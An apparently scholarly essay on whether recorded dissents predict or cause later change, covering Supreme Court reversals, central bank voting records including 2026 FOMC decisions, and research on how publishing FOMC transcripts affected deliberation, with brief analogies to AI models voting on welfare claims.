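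Larger datasets support the same conclusion. Cape and Kastellec (2026), in *Precedent and Bargaining on the U.S. Supreme Court*, measured the ideological distance between the Court that set a precedent and the Court that later dealt with it, for the years 1953 to 2023. This distance predicted when the Court would limit, distinguish or overrule the precedent. The distance between the middle members of the two majorities was the best predictor, and the distance between the justices who wrote the two opinions was a poor one. The study was designed to learn which justices control an opinion's content, so it did not compare ideology with the quality of old dissents. Epstein and colleagues found no significant effect of ideological distance, but their data cover only nine terms, and Kennedy was the Court's middle justice in all of them.

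Schultz and Bourgault report in *John Roberts' Supreme Court* that from 2005 to 2022 Republican-appointed justices voted to reject constitutional precedents far more often than Democratic-appointed ones. They take this as evidence that partisanship has overcome respect for precedent. They drew on decisions that overturned precedents, though, and Epstein and colleagues had warned against judging a justice's respect for precedent from such decisions alone, because they omit votes to keep precedents. The finding shows which justices voted for change, but liberal justices may have had fewer chances to overturn precedents they disliked because the Court had a conservative majority.

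Still, judges do sometimes change their minds. In 1956 the Court allowed military courts to try the civilian wives of servicemen abroad, over a dissent by three justices. A year later, after a rehearing, it reversed itself in *Reid v. Covert*. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who had voted with the 1956 majority, explained that after more time to reflect he no longer accepted its reasoning. A new justice, William Brennan, also voted for the reversal. Justice Lewis Powell, who had given the *Bowers* majority its fifth vote, changed his mind only after he had retired. In 1990 he said that on rereading the opinions he thought the dissent had the better of the arguments.

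A dissent may be most likely to persuade judges who took no part in the original decision and have no duty to follow it. Smelcer describes a 1991 case in which the District of Columbia's appeals court ruled that trial courts could not hear a challenge to the way the immigration service ran a legalization program. Judge Patricia Wald dissented. The Ninth Circuit, which the ruling did not bind, soon faced the same question, and Judge Alfred Goodwin wrote in a private memorandum to his colleagues there that Wald's dissent effectively refuted the majority. This is better evidence of persuasion than a citation in a published opinion, because Goodwin told his colleagues what had convinced him before they decided. An appeals officer at the welfare agency is in a similar position if the file contains both the majority's reasons and the objection.

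### From *Roe* to *Dobbs*

In 1973 the Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion in *Roe v. Wade*, by seven votes to two. Justice Byron White, in dissent, called the decision an exercise of "raw judicial power". Justice Samuel Alito repeated the phrase with approval in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022), which overruled *Roe*. He also used an argument from White's 1986 dissent to help justify overruling a precedent. White had argued that when the Court reads into the Constitution a right that isn't there, voters cannot correct the error through ordinary legislation.

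White's arguments were as available in 1992 as they were in 2022. He and Rehnquist, the other dissenter from *Roe*, were still on the Court when it decided *Casey*. They, Scalia and Clarence Thomas would have overruled *Roe* then, but they were one vote short. In 2022 five justices voted to overrule it, and three of those five had joined the Court since 2017. The old dissents gave Alito wording and a line of argument, but the result would very likely have been the same without them.

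However, new justices and old arguments can overlap as explanations. Smelcer argues that a dissent can help a political minority organize and plan its lawsuits. A dissent might also help a movement decide which judges to support, and those judges might then cast the votes needed for a reversal. None of these studies measures that effect, and comparing the Court's membership before and after a reversal would not reveal it.

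*Dobbs* also discarded the undue-burden test, which O'Connor had first proposed in dissent and the Court had used for thirty years. Her dissent would have counted as vindicated in 1993 but rejected in 2023. A later majority's approval, like a reversal by a full appeals court, shows which view most of the judges support, but that view may still be wrong.

### Ginsburg's dissent and the Ledbetter Act

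When a case depends on the meaning of a statute, Congress can act on the dissent instead of a later court. Lilly Ledbetter, a supervisor at a Goodyear tire plant in Alabama, sued because the company had paid her less than men in similar jobs. The law gave her 180 days to complain about a discriminatory decision. She argued that every reduced paycheck was a new act of discrimination. In May 2007 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, five to four, and held that she had complained too late. Ginsburg dissented, objecting that the rule required workers to sue before they could realistically find out that they were underpaid, and called on Congress to act.

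Members of the House quickly took up Ginsburg's reasoning. Feldman quotes Steny Hoyer, who repeated her point that the original decision had "infected" each later paycheck, and Nancy Boyda, who presented the bill as the response to Ginsburg's call. The House passed the bill in the summer of 2007, but in 2008 its supporters could not get the sixty votes needed to end debate in the Senate. The 2008 election then enlarged the Democratic majorities and made Barack Obama president. In January 2009 the House approved the final bill 250 to 177, and Obama signed it. Under the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, each paycheck that reflects a discriminatory decision starts a new period for filing a complaint.

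The link between dissent and correction is closer in *Ledbetter* than in *Dobbs*, because legislators cited the dissent when arguing for the change and wrote its central idea into law. But Ledbetter's lawyers had already made this paycheck argument to the Court. Ginsburg's dissent added a justice's authority, a clear explanation of how pay discrimination stays hidden, and a public request to Congress. The bill's supporters had all of this in 2008 and still lost, so that year's election probably determined when the law changed.

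Goodyear never had to pay Ledbetter the difference. Correcting a rule often doesn't help the person whose case exposed the error, and the same could happen at the welfare agency. If officials rewrite the instruction on insurance payments, claimants the agency has already turned away will get their money only if someone finds their files. A searchable log of objections would make those files much easier to find, because officials could look up every rejection that drew the same objection from a model.

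## Do dissenting votes on interest rates foretell or cause later changes?

Committees that set interest rates take up much the same question every few weeks, so researchers can check many dissents against what the committee did next. In five European countries, rates later tended to move in the direction the minority had wanted. This makes dissents useful for forecasting rate changes, but it doesn't show that they cause them. Older records from the United States suggest that members who dissent have less influence at the next few meetings.

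### How well votes predict the next change

The usual measure of the minority's position is voting skew, the average interest rate that members voted for minus the rate the committee adopted. It comes from Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004), who studied the Bank of England's votes from 1997 to 2002. A positive skew means the outvoted members, on balance, wanted a higher rate. The skew is zero if the vote is unanimous or if equal numbers dissent by equal amounts in opposite directions.

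Horváth, Šmídková and Zápal (2012), in *Central Banks' Voting Records and Future Policy*, applied this measure to votes from 1997 to 2009 in the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Sweden and the United Kingdom. For each country they estimated an equation of this form:

pressure for a change at the next meeting = *b*₁ × skew + *b*₂ × latest change + *b*₃ × market expectations

Because nobody can observe pressure directly, the researchers sorted the actual changes into four or five categories, from a large cut to a large rise, and used ordered probit, a method that treats the categories as stretches of one continuous scale. They included the latest change because central banks tend to move in several small steps in the same direction. They measured market expectations as the interest rate on twelve-month loans between banks minus the rate on three-month loans, on the day before the central bank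 published the votes. This gap tends to widen when traders expect rates to rise. If traders already knew everything they could learn from the votes, *b*₁ would be close to zero.

| Country | Meetings in the estimate | Share of votes that were split | Estimate of *b*₁ | How often the next change went the minority's way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech Republic | 75 | 46% | 1.14 | 71% |
| Hungary | 40 | 70% | 0.62 | 67% |
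| Poland | 108 | 46% | 0.63 | 64% |
| Sweden | 90 | 19% | 1.27 | 80% |
| United Kingdom | 142 | 59% | 1.5 to 1.6 | 54% |

The estimate of *b*₁ was positive in every country. The result is unlikely to be due to chance in four of them, but the Hungarian result, from only 40 meetings, is weaker. The estimates are on the hidden scale of pressure, not in percentage points, so their sizes cannot be compared between countries.

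The last column is easier to interpret. It covers meetings at which the committee left the rate unchanged and at least a quarter of the members dissented. Smaller minorities were a less reliable signal, perhaps because a lone dissenter sometimes dissents out of habit or with a future appointment in mind. The percentages have no baseline, though. While rates are climbing, a forecaster who always predicts another rise will often be right without looking at the votes. The equation handles this problem better because it accounts for the latest change and traders' expectations.

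The Polish central bank published its votes at least six weeks after each meeting, too late for traders and newspapers to use them to put pressure on the committee before the next one. The skew still predicted the next change. When Horváth and colleagues added the skew to the equation, a measure of fit with a maximum of 1 rose from 0.23 to 0.33. The prediction therefore doesn't depend on publicity, but committee members knew how their colleagues had voted, so the dissenters could still have persuaded them.

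For most of the period, the Czech central bank released only the vote count, without names, and the skew predicted rate changes there too. An unattributed count like the one Australia now publishes can therefore be enough for a forecaster.

### The Fed's votes in 2026

On July 29, 2026, the FOMC voted 9 to 3 to hold its benchmark rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent. The statement from the Federal Reserve (2026) named the dissenters as Beth Hammack, Neel Kashkari and Lorie Logan, the presidents of the Cleveland, Minneapolis and Dallas reserve banks. All three wanted a rise of a quarter of a point. With twelve voters, the skew in percentage points was

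(9 × 0 + 3 × 0.25) / 12 = 0.0625.

Exactly a quarter of the voters had dissented from the decision to hold the rate, so the meeting would just have met the threshold for the last column of the European table. Seven weeks later the committee voted 12 to 0 to raise the rate to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent, as Rogers (2026) reported in *Fed under Warsh hands down unanimous September rate decision*. It was the first rise in three years.

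| Meeting | Vote | Decision | Skew (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29 | 8–4 | Hold | −0.02 |
| July 29 | 9–3 | Hold | +0.06 |
| September 16 | 12–0 | Raise by 0.25 | 0 |
| October 28 | 10–2 | Hold | +0.04 |

The skew of the April vote was a poor guide to the next rate change. It was slightly negative because Governor Stephen Miran wanted a quarter-point cut, but the next change was a rise in September. Hammack, Kashkari and Logan also dissented in April. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), they agreed with holding the rate but objected to wording that hinted at a future cut. Skew counts only the rates that members vote for, so it does not reflect these three objections, although the reasons given for them were a better guide to the next change than Miran's vote.

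Skew also counts dissents equally, whoever casts them. In October, Hammack dissented again, and Cook dissented for the first time since joining the board in 2022. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the Indeed Hiring Lab, told Gioino that she had expected Hammack's vote after hearing her speak two weeks earlier, and that Cook's was more surprising. In the appeals courts, dissents from unexpected judges had more effect on the chance of review, so a version of skew that gave extra weight to unexpected dissents might forecast better.

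By December 5 the committee had not yet held its last meeting of the year, due in mid-December, so it was too early to tell whether the October dissents foretold a rate rise. On the morning of the October decision, before the dissents were public, traders already put the odds of a December rise at 86 percent, according to Irwin (2026) in *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*. Even if rates do rise, the dissents will have added little to what traders already expected.

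The July episode has the same weakness. The Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026) report that, going into that meeting, market prices fully reflected a quarter-point rise by September. The typical respondent to the Fed's own survey expected no change in 2026 or 2027, but a trader who followed market prices would have expected the rise even without the three dissents. A single case also cannot show how the September vote would have gone if the three had voted with the majority in July.

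### New data or an earlier mistake?

When a full appeals court reverses a panel, it rules on the same facts, but the FOMC never votes again on an earlier meeting's rate. In September it decides what the rate should be then, so its July and September decisions may differ and both be right.

Explaining the September rise, the Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, said that everyone had agreed in July that inflation was too high, but most members had thought it wiser to "await new information". He had since said that to leave the rate alone, members must be confident that underlying inflation was moving toward the 2 percent target "clearly and at sufficient speed". According to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), the committee now judged that inflation had not met this standard. On this account, the majority was acting on new evidence rather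 than correcting a mistake.

The dissenters, however, could argue that the case for a rise was already strong enough in July, because inflation barely changed between June and August. At the July meeting, the Fed's staff estimated that prices had risen 3.7 percent over the year to June, or 3.3 percent without food and energy. In September, Warsh put the August figures at about 3.6 and 3.2 percent. The majority could reply that it had reasonably hoped for a larger fall, and that Warsh also cited a stronger economy and higher commodity prices. The change in the rate is compatible with both accounts.

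Likewise, the European results show that committees often moved toward the minority's position, but not how often the earlier decision had been wrong. A committee can also make a mistake that it never corrects, for example if it holds the rate too low and a fall in oil prices then brings inflation down. A forecaster would count the dissent from that decision as a false signal, even though the dissenter was right.

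### What dissent costs the dissenter

*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how much influence FOMC members have. The researchers used the transcripts of all 268 meetings from 1966 to 1990. They left out later years because the Fed's 1993 decision to publish transcripts had changed how members talked. At least two research assistants read each transcript and noted which rate each participant wanted and why, and the researchers made the final classifications.

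On average, 18 percent of participants ended the discussion wanting a rate at least a quarter of a point away from the one the committee chose, and the share was similar among those with a vote. Yet only about 8 percent of votes were dissents, so more than half of the voters who wanted a clearly different rate must have gone along with the majority. A member whose preferred rate was a full percentage point away from the committee's average preference was only about 6 points more likely to dissent. The chair made more difference, as members were almost 12 points more likely to dissent under William Miller, in the late 1970s, than under William McChesney Martin, who led the Fed until 1970. A skew calculated from votes therefore leaves out much of the disagreement, and how much it leaves out depends partly on who is chair.

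The researchers then measured pass-through, their term for how much the committee's decision moved, on average, for each percentage point of change that a participant wanted. It was 0.82 for the chair, 0.42 for governors, 0.39 for regional presidents with a vote and 0.34 for those without one.

These numbers partly reflect things other than power. All the participants saw the same economy, so their wishes would match the decision to some extent even if nobody listened to them. A chair who sounds out colleagues and then proposes what most of them will accept will also appear more powerful than he is. Howes and colleagues partly answered the second objection in slides from June 2026. If the chair were only announcing the consensus, the decision should follow the middle voter about as closely as it follows the chair, but pass-through for the middle voter other than the chair was only 0.55.

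Members who had recently dissented had lower pass-through. In the simplest version of the estimate, it was

0.42 − 0.08 × (number of dissents in the previous four meetings).

When a member with no recent dissents wanted a rise of half a point, the committee's decision was higher by about 0.21 points on average. This fell to 0.17 after one dissent and 0.13 after two, so each dissent was associated with a loss of almost 20 percent of the member's original pass-through. Another version, based only on whether the member had dissented at all in those four meetings, found a loss of about a third, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. The June slides put the loss after one dissent at roughly 20 to 30 percent, after allowing for how extreme or isolated the member's views were.

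Howes and colleagues combined the four meetings after a dissent, so their estimates do not show whether the loss fades within that time or continues beyond it. Four meetings took about four and a half months at the time and would take about six at eight meetings a year.

The researchers offer two explanations for the gap between dissenters' wishes and the committee's later decisions. The chair may punish dissenters by giving their views less weight, which would also help to explain why dissent is so rare. Or members may dissent only once they see that they have lost the argument and that the committee will keep moving in a direction they dislike. In that case, the gap would have opened up even if they had voted with the majority. The researchers favor the first explanation, but their controls cannot rule out the second, because the transcripts don't record what each member privately expected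 the committee to do next.

If punishment is the explanation, its severity probably depends on the chair. Warsh took office asking for a "good family fight". *Early dissents versus Fed chief Warsh are the most since 1970* (Burns, 2026) reports that no chair since the 1970s had met so much opposition so early. Members may expect milder punishment for dissenting under him than under earlier chairs, although nobody will be able to check the transcripts for years.

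The welfare agency could accidentally create a similar penalty if its software gives more weight to models that have often agreed with the final decision. A model that objects would then count for less in the next claim, even if its objection was right. The agency could avoid this by adjusting the weights only after an appeals officer has established which model was correct.

### How a dissent can predict a change without causing it

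The European finding that rates move toward dissenters is compatible with the American finding that dissenters lose influence. In the American data, pass-through falls from 0.42 to 0.34 after a dissent but stays positive, so the committee still tends to move in the direction the dissenter wants, only by less. A dissent can therefore help a forecaster predict the direction of rate changes even while the dissenter is losing influence.

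More importantly, a dissenter may react sooner than the others to the same news. Suppose inflation climbs from 3 percent to 3.5 and then to 4 over three meetings. One member thinks 3.5 percent justifies a rise, while the rest would act only at 4. She dissents at the second meeting, and the committee raises the rate at the third. The skew in the votes correctly predicted the rise, but the committee would have raised the rate at the same meeting even if she had voted with the majority.

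Howes and colleagues found a kind of disagreement that could easily produce this pattern. FOMC members received the same staff forecasts but differed over how the economy works. Those who believed interest rates mainly affect prices were more likely to cite inflation as a reason for changing the rate, while those who believed rates mainly affect output were more likely to cite output. As inflation rises, the first group will tend to want an increase earlier, so its dissents would come before many increases that rising inflation would have caused anyway.

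It is also possible that dissenters had real influence in Europe but not in the United States. The two studies cover different committees and mostly different decades, and the American study describes a committee with an unusually dominant chair.

Regional presidents take turns voting on a yearly schedule unrelated to the state of the economy, which allows a rough test of whether recording a dissent gives a member leverage. If being able to record a dissent gave presidents much leverage, their pass-through should be clearly higher in the years when they vote. It was 0.39 for voting presidents and 0.34 for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison includes presidents who agreed with the majority, and it cannot separate the effect of a dissent from that of the vote itself. A better test would compare presidents who disagreed with the decision by the same amount,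 some in voting years and some not, to see whether the committee moved further toward those who had recorded a dissent.

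## Does publishing the record improve or harm deliberation?

Committee members who know that outsiders will read their words may prepare better, but they may also keep their doubts to themselves. The best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve, where members of the Federal Open Market Committee learned in 1993 that the public would one day read transcripts of their meetings. Researchers agree that the discussions changed, but they disagree about whether the committee's judgment suffered.

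### What a group gains from disagreement

Losing some disagreement would do harm if disagreement helps groups decide correctly. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) tested whether it does in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. In their hidden-profile task, the facts that every member knows point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only by pooling facts that only some members know.

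Groups of three students played an airline's selection committee and chose one of four pilots. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. Each student received only six of the ten facts about each candidate. For C, all three students saw the three bad points and one good one, and each saw a different two of the other six good points. For each weaker candidate, all three saw the four good points, and each saw a different two of the six bad ones. Each student therefore saw three good points and three bad ones for C, but four good points and only two bad ones for each of the others. In trials beforehand, 87 percent of people given all the facts chose C, compared with 11 percent of people given only one student's share of the facts.

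The students first chose a candidate privately, and the researchers then formed groups with different combinations of preferences. Each group had to reach a unanimous decision.

| Before the discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |
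| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

Disagreement helped even when every member started out wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 percent of the available facts, while groups that agreed from the start talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54 percent. In one group that agreed from the start, the members told each other whom they preferred and exchanged no facts at all. The longer discussions brought out more about C, and this accounted for the higher success rate. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

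The gap between 7 and 26 percent was barely statistically significant, and an earlier experiment had found no such benefit. Stasser and Titus (1985) tried to create disagreement by giving group members different facts, but 12 percent of those groups solved the task, compared with 24 percent of groups meant to agree. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues believe this method had not reliably produced disagreement, so they sorted students by their actual preferences, which meant their own groups were not fully random.

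The unanimity rule also matters, because two students could not outvote the third and so had to deal with the objection. In a welfare agency that decides by majority, two models can outvote the third and leave its objection unanswered. The objection could then have an effect only later, through the record.

### Sincere and assigned objections

If even a mistaken objection helps, a group that agrees too easily could appoint someone to object. Experiments suggest that this works less well than a sincere objection. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which each participant considered a compensation case and learned that two other people also favored a low payment. Another person, B, either agreed or argued for a high payment. Some participants believed that B sincerely favored the high payment, while others believed that the experimenter had asked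 B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written all the arguments in advance, and B's were the same in both versions. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. The devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. They compared a sincere objector with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to hold the assigned view, and one known to reject it. The sincere objector did better than all three. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people cannot really argue with somebody who is pretending.

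An assigned objection may still be better than none. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews that found devil's advocates improve group decisions, though the benefit may come from the more orderly procedure rather than the disagreement. The *Minority Sentinel* panel assigned one of its AI models the role of challenger, but these experiments cannot show whether models, like people, give less weight to an assigned objection.

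### What career-concerns theory predicts

Publicity might discourage sincere objections in particular. Economists study this with career-concerns theory, which assumes that decision-makers want to look able or unbiased to the people who control their future jobs or standing. Outsiders cannot observe ability directly, so they infer it from the performance they can see.

This gives members a reason to prepare, as Bengt Holmström (1999) showed. If *h* is how clearly outsiders can see a member's latest performance, and *H* is how much they already know about the member, the weight they give to the new evidence is

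*h* / (*H* + *h*).

If publication raises *h* from 1 to 3, the weight rises from 0.50 to 0.75 for a newcomer with an *H* of 1, but only from 0.10 to 0.25 for a veteran with an *H* of 9. Holmström's full formula adds up similar weights for later periods, with distant periods counting for less. Publication should therefore make members work harder, especially newcomers. Economists call this the discipline effect.

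Publicity can also make members agree too readily. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, explain why with a committee of three. Some people are smart and always read the economy correctly, while the rest are right only half the time, and nobody knows which kind he is. Two smart members can never disagree, so outsiders who see a disagreement conclude that somebody is guessing. They never learn who was right, but the odd one out looks worst. If *π* is the share of smart people, the chance that a lone objector is smart is

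*π* × (1 − *π*) / (1 + *π*).

When *π* is one half, a member who dissents alone has a 17 percent chance of being smart. The two members who agree each have a 50 percent chance, and if all three agree, each has a 64 percent chance. A member who expects to dissent alone therefore has a reason to keep quiet, even if the objection is correct. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, said that a young president with a family to feed "tends to be more moderate in his opposition to Governors".

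Whether publicity leads to too much agreement or too little depends partly on how well members know their own ability. When they know it, an able member can confidently contradict what everyone expects, and a less able one may do the same to look able. Models by Prendergast and Stole (1996) and by Levy (2007) predict this exaggerated independence.

A laboratory experiment can change what observers see while holding everything else constant. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) reports that Fehrler and Hughes tested transparency this way and found evidence of conformity. But laboratory participants do not have twenty-year careers at stake.

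### How the FOMC learned about its transcripts

The Fed's staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They typed a nearly verbatim transcript of each meeting and later recorded over the tapes. Members knew about the taping and believed that no record of it remained once the minutes were published, but the staff had kept a copy of each transcript.

In 1993 Representative Henry Gonzalez, angry about the Fed's secrecy and about leaks to the markets, pressed it to be more open. Most members learned of the archive during a conference call on October 15, while preparing for a House Banking Committee hearing. Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, opposed publication. He told Congress that members had to be free to try out half-formed ideas, and that a public record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

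The pressure continued, and the Fed soon agreed to publish its existing transcripts once they were five years old. It did not immediately promise to publish future ones, but members thought it very likely, and this became formal policy in February 1995. From the November 1993 meeting onwards, members therefore assumed that the public would eventually read what they said.

This gave researchers an unusual chance to compare word-for-word records of people who believed they were speaking in private with records of many of the same people after they knew otherwise. The change came as a surprise and was not a response to any problem with the committee's discussions. The comparison is imperfect because at least three or four members had heard about the archive earlier, but leaving them out does not weaken the main results of Hansen and colleagues.

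The Fed already published each member's vote before 1993, so the episode shows what happens when an institution also publishes the discussion that led to the votes. It cannot show the effect of starting to record dissents.

### Did members disagree less?

Meade and Stasavage (2004), in *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent*, were the first to use the episode. They compared meetings from 1989 to 1997, at which Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the other members responded in turn, and the committee then voted. In the 2008 version, they report that members became less likely to disagree aloud with Greenspan's proposal, after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Meade (2010), in *Federal Reserve Transcript Publication and Regional Representation*, found that the result also held after allowing for regional differences.

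Meade and Stasavage conclude that publication hindered free discussion and may have allowed Greenspan's views to dominate. They judged the quality of deliberation by the willingness to voice disagreement, and did not test whether the resulting interest rates were worse.

They also checked the votes, which should not have changed because they had been public all along. Their statistical model showed no effect on the votes. The raw counts, which Swank and colleagues took from the same dataset, are less reassuring. These counts cover the voting members at 32 meetings before 1993 and 32 after it.

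| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes and opinions counted | 325 | 320 | −2% |
| Disagreements voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| by regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |
| by governors | 16 | 2 | −88% |
| by regional presidents | 19 | 11 | −42% |

Dissenting votes fell by more than voiced disagreements. If members had only become more afraid of embarrassment over their spoken remarks, the number of dissenting votes should have stayed about the same. The later decisions may have been easier, but Swank and colleagues doubt it. They count ten rate changes by the committee in the later period and five in the earlier one. Seven of the later changes were increases, some of which displeased the Clinton administration.

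### Did the real debate move elsewhere?

Swank and colleagues suggest that members settled their differences before the meeting began, which would explain both the speech and the votes. Their mathematical theory compares three arrangements.

If the meeting is secret, members speak openly to each other but still want to look united afterwards. Suppose a three-member committee is justified in changing rates only when all three members independently favor it. Outsiders who see a change then infer that everyone agreed, and think better of the members. If half of all people are smart, the chance that a member is smart is 64 percent after a change and 46 percent otherwise. So when only two members favor a change, the committee may make it anyway to improve its reputation.

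If outsiders see the whole discussion, the committee can't use its decision to hide disagreement, so it makes the best decision its information allows. But the members dislike looking divided, so they have a reason to meet privately first.

In the arrangement that Swank and colleagues think the Fed adopted, two governors hold such a pre-meeting and the regional president cannot attend. Suppose a change is justified if two of the three favor it. If the governors disagree, the president's opinion should settle the matter. But the governors may agree beforehand to oppose the change together and outvote the president. In the published transcript, the governors then agree and the president appears isolated.

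Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would lead to one-on-one discussions before meetings. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, later said that Greenspan at first visited the governors individually before each meeting, and later held the discussions at a board meeting on the preceding Monday. Meyer called the Monday discussions "a much truer give-and-take" than the next day's prepared presentations. The regional presidents did not take part.

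Disagreement fell much more among governors, who work in the same building, which fits this account. However, Meyer joined the Fed after the change, so his recollections cannot show that these conversations were new. The counts would also look similar if members had just deferred more to Greenspan. Nobody recorded the private talks, so there is no way to check whether they contained the arguments that had disappeared from the transcripts.

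If the debate did move, publication made the record less complete. A historian can find out why the committee rejected an alternative from the secret-era transcripts, but for later years the argument may exist only in the memories of the people who were in the room.

### Did members prepare better?

Hansen and colleagues looked for benefits as well as harm. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members present their reading of the economy, usually from notes prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal, with more room to improvise. The researchers counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program that sorts text into topics by which words tend to occur together.

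In the second part, members used 30 percent more words after the change but made 16 percent fewer separate statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They also cited 45 percent more numbers. The meetings had become more scripted. But these differences might reflect changes in the economy, or the Fed's light editing of the later transcripts, which could have removed short interruptions.

The researchers therefore used the prediction that publicity affects newcomers most. For the 19 members who were serving when the news came out, they estimated

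outcome = member's usual level + meeting's usual level + *η* × experience + *φ* × experience after the change,

where experience is the number of years a member has worked in the Federal Reserve System. The second term removes anything that affected everyone at a meeting, such as a recession, and *φ* measures how publication changed the difference between newcomers and veterans. When members discussed the economy, the estimate of *φ* for the count of numbers was −0.21. Compared with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience, a newcomer thus gained about 20 × 0.21 = 4.2 numbers per meeting, or roughly half the earlier average. Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as better preparation.

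In the discussion of the chair's proposal, newcomers became more cautious. Relative to the same veteran, their statements fell by 34 percent and their questions by 52 percent. They covered fewer topics and chose topics more like those of members who agreed with Greenspan. This last result is weaker because the researchers predicted agreement from the topics of a speech. When they instead used disagreements that a reader had identified in the transcripts, newcomers did not change significantly more than veterans.

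To compare the benefit with the harm, Hansen and colleagues counted a member as influential if others later took up the same topics, especially if those others were influential too. After publication, newcomers gained influence on the committee and on Greenspan. Their influence on his topics at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent relative to veterans, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, and probably stronger.

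It is hard to tell influence from anticipation with this measure. A newcomer who plays safe by choosing topics that Greenspan is likely to raise at the next meeting will appear to have influenced him. The evidence of influence within a single meeting is more convincing, because it links newcomers' prepared remarks on the economy, in which they had become less like their colleagues, to what others said later that day. That influence also rose, but by at most 7 percent for the committee as a whole. In either case, a topic can spread through a committee without improving its decisions.

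### Were the recommendations more often right?

Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They used 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008, and took what members said they wanted in the discussion, not their formal votes. In their model, a member's recommendation comes about as follows:

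1. The economy is either in a boom, which calls for a higher interest rate, or in a recession, which calls for a lower one.
2. Some members are experts and know which it is. Each of the others receives an imperfect signal, and some receive better signals than others.
3. Each non-expert has a personal leaning. One who worries most about unemployment needs stronger evidence of a boom before recommending a higher rate.
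4. Non-experts also want outsiders to take them for experts. Under secrecy outsiders see only the committee's decision, and under publicity they see each recommendation.

The researchers estimated each member's leaning, quality of information and concern for reputation, and then calculated how the members would have behaved if the whole period had been secret or the whole period public. Their measure of quality is

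The overall chance of a correct recommendation is (chance of a boom × chance of a correct recommendation in a boom) + (chance of a recession × chance of a correct recommendation in a recession).

Publicity made correct recommendations more likely in recessions, less likely in booms, and more likely overall. Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose booms make up 40 percent of cases and recessions the rest. Under secrecy, members are right in 95 percent of booms and 75 percent of recessions. Under publicity, the figures are 92 and 82 percent. The overall rate rises from 83 to 86 percent. But someone who considered a mistake in a boom more than three and a half times as bad as one in a recession would still prefer secrecy here.

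The improvement came mainly from members hiding their leanings. A member who habitually favors high rates looks biased if outsiders can follow every recommendation, so he moves closer to what an expert would say. A colleague who favors low rates does the same from the other side. The two then disagree less, although neither has suppressed any useful information. A fall in disagreement can therefore be a sign of better recommendations, which reverses the usual interpretation of Meade and Stasavage's result.

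Publicity did not moderate everyone, however. After the change, regional presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own districts. Under publicity, a typical president's estimated chance of disagreeing with the chair was 29 percent when district unemployment was 3 points below the national rate, and zero when it was a little over 3 points above. Under secrecy, disagreement had no clear relationship to district unemployment. In the model, this attention to local conditions leads to more mistakes about what the country as a whole needs.

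The researchers could not directly observe whether the economy called for a higher rate, so they inferred the "correct" choice from staff forecasts and the pattern of the members' own recommendations. If nearly all the members shared a mistaken view of the economy, the model could count their recommendations as correct. The model also assumes that outsiders in the secret period saw only the final decision, although they could see the votes too. The researchers added formal votes in a separate check and concluded that this simplification did not matter much.

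### Why the verdicts differ

How much the missing disagreements matter depends largely on what they would have contained. In the hidden-profile experiment, each student held facts that the others lacked, so a quick agreement left those facts unused. FOMC members all receive the same staff forecasts, and some of their disagreements come from different priorities. Losing those disagreements need not make the decision worse. But regional presidents also bring confidential reports from local businesses, and a president who withholds one deprives the committee of information. We cannot tell from the four studies how many of the missing objections were of each kind.

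The studies also make different comparisons. Meade and Stasavage compare the whole committee before and after 1993, so anything else that changed in those years could affect their result. Hansen and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing newcomers with veterans, but if all members had become equally guarded, their comparison would show no change. Iaryczower and colleagues can estimate the effect on every member, but only by relying on a model for what nobody observed.

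Iaryczower and colleagues also reach their favorable verdict for a different reason than Hansen and colleagues, who credit publicity with better preparation. Iaryczower and colleagues assume that publicity does not change the quality of a member's information, so their estimate excludes any benefit from better preparation. If members did prepare better, the estimate is too low. If governors did agree on their positions in private, it could be too high or too low, because some of the published recommendations were then joint positions rather than individual judgments.

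None of these studies compares the committee's decisions with an independent standard, such as what the rate should have been given later inflation and unemployment. There is good evidence that publication changed how members spoke, but much weaker evidence about how it affected the quality of their interest rate decisions, which it may have improved or harmed.

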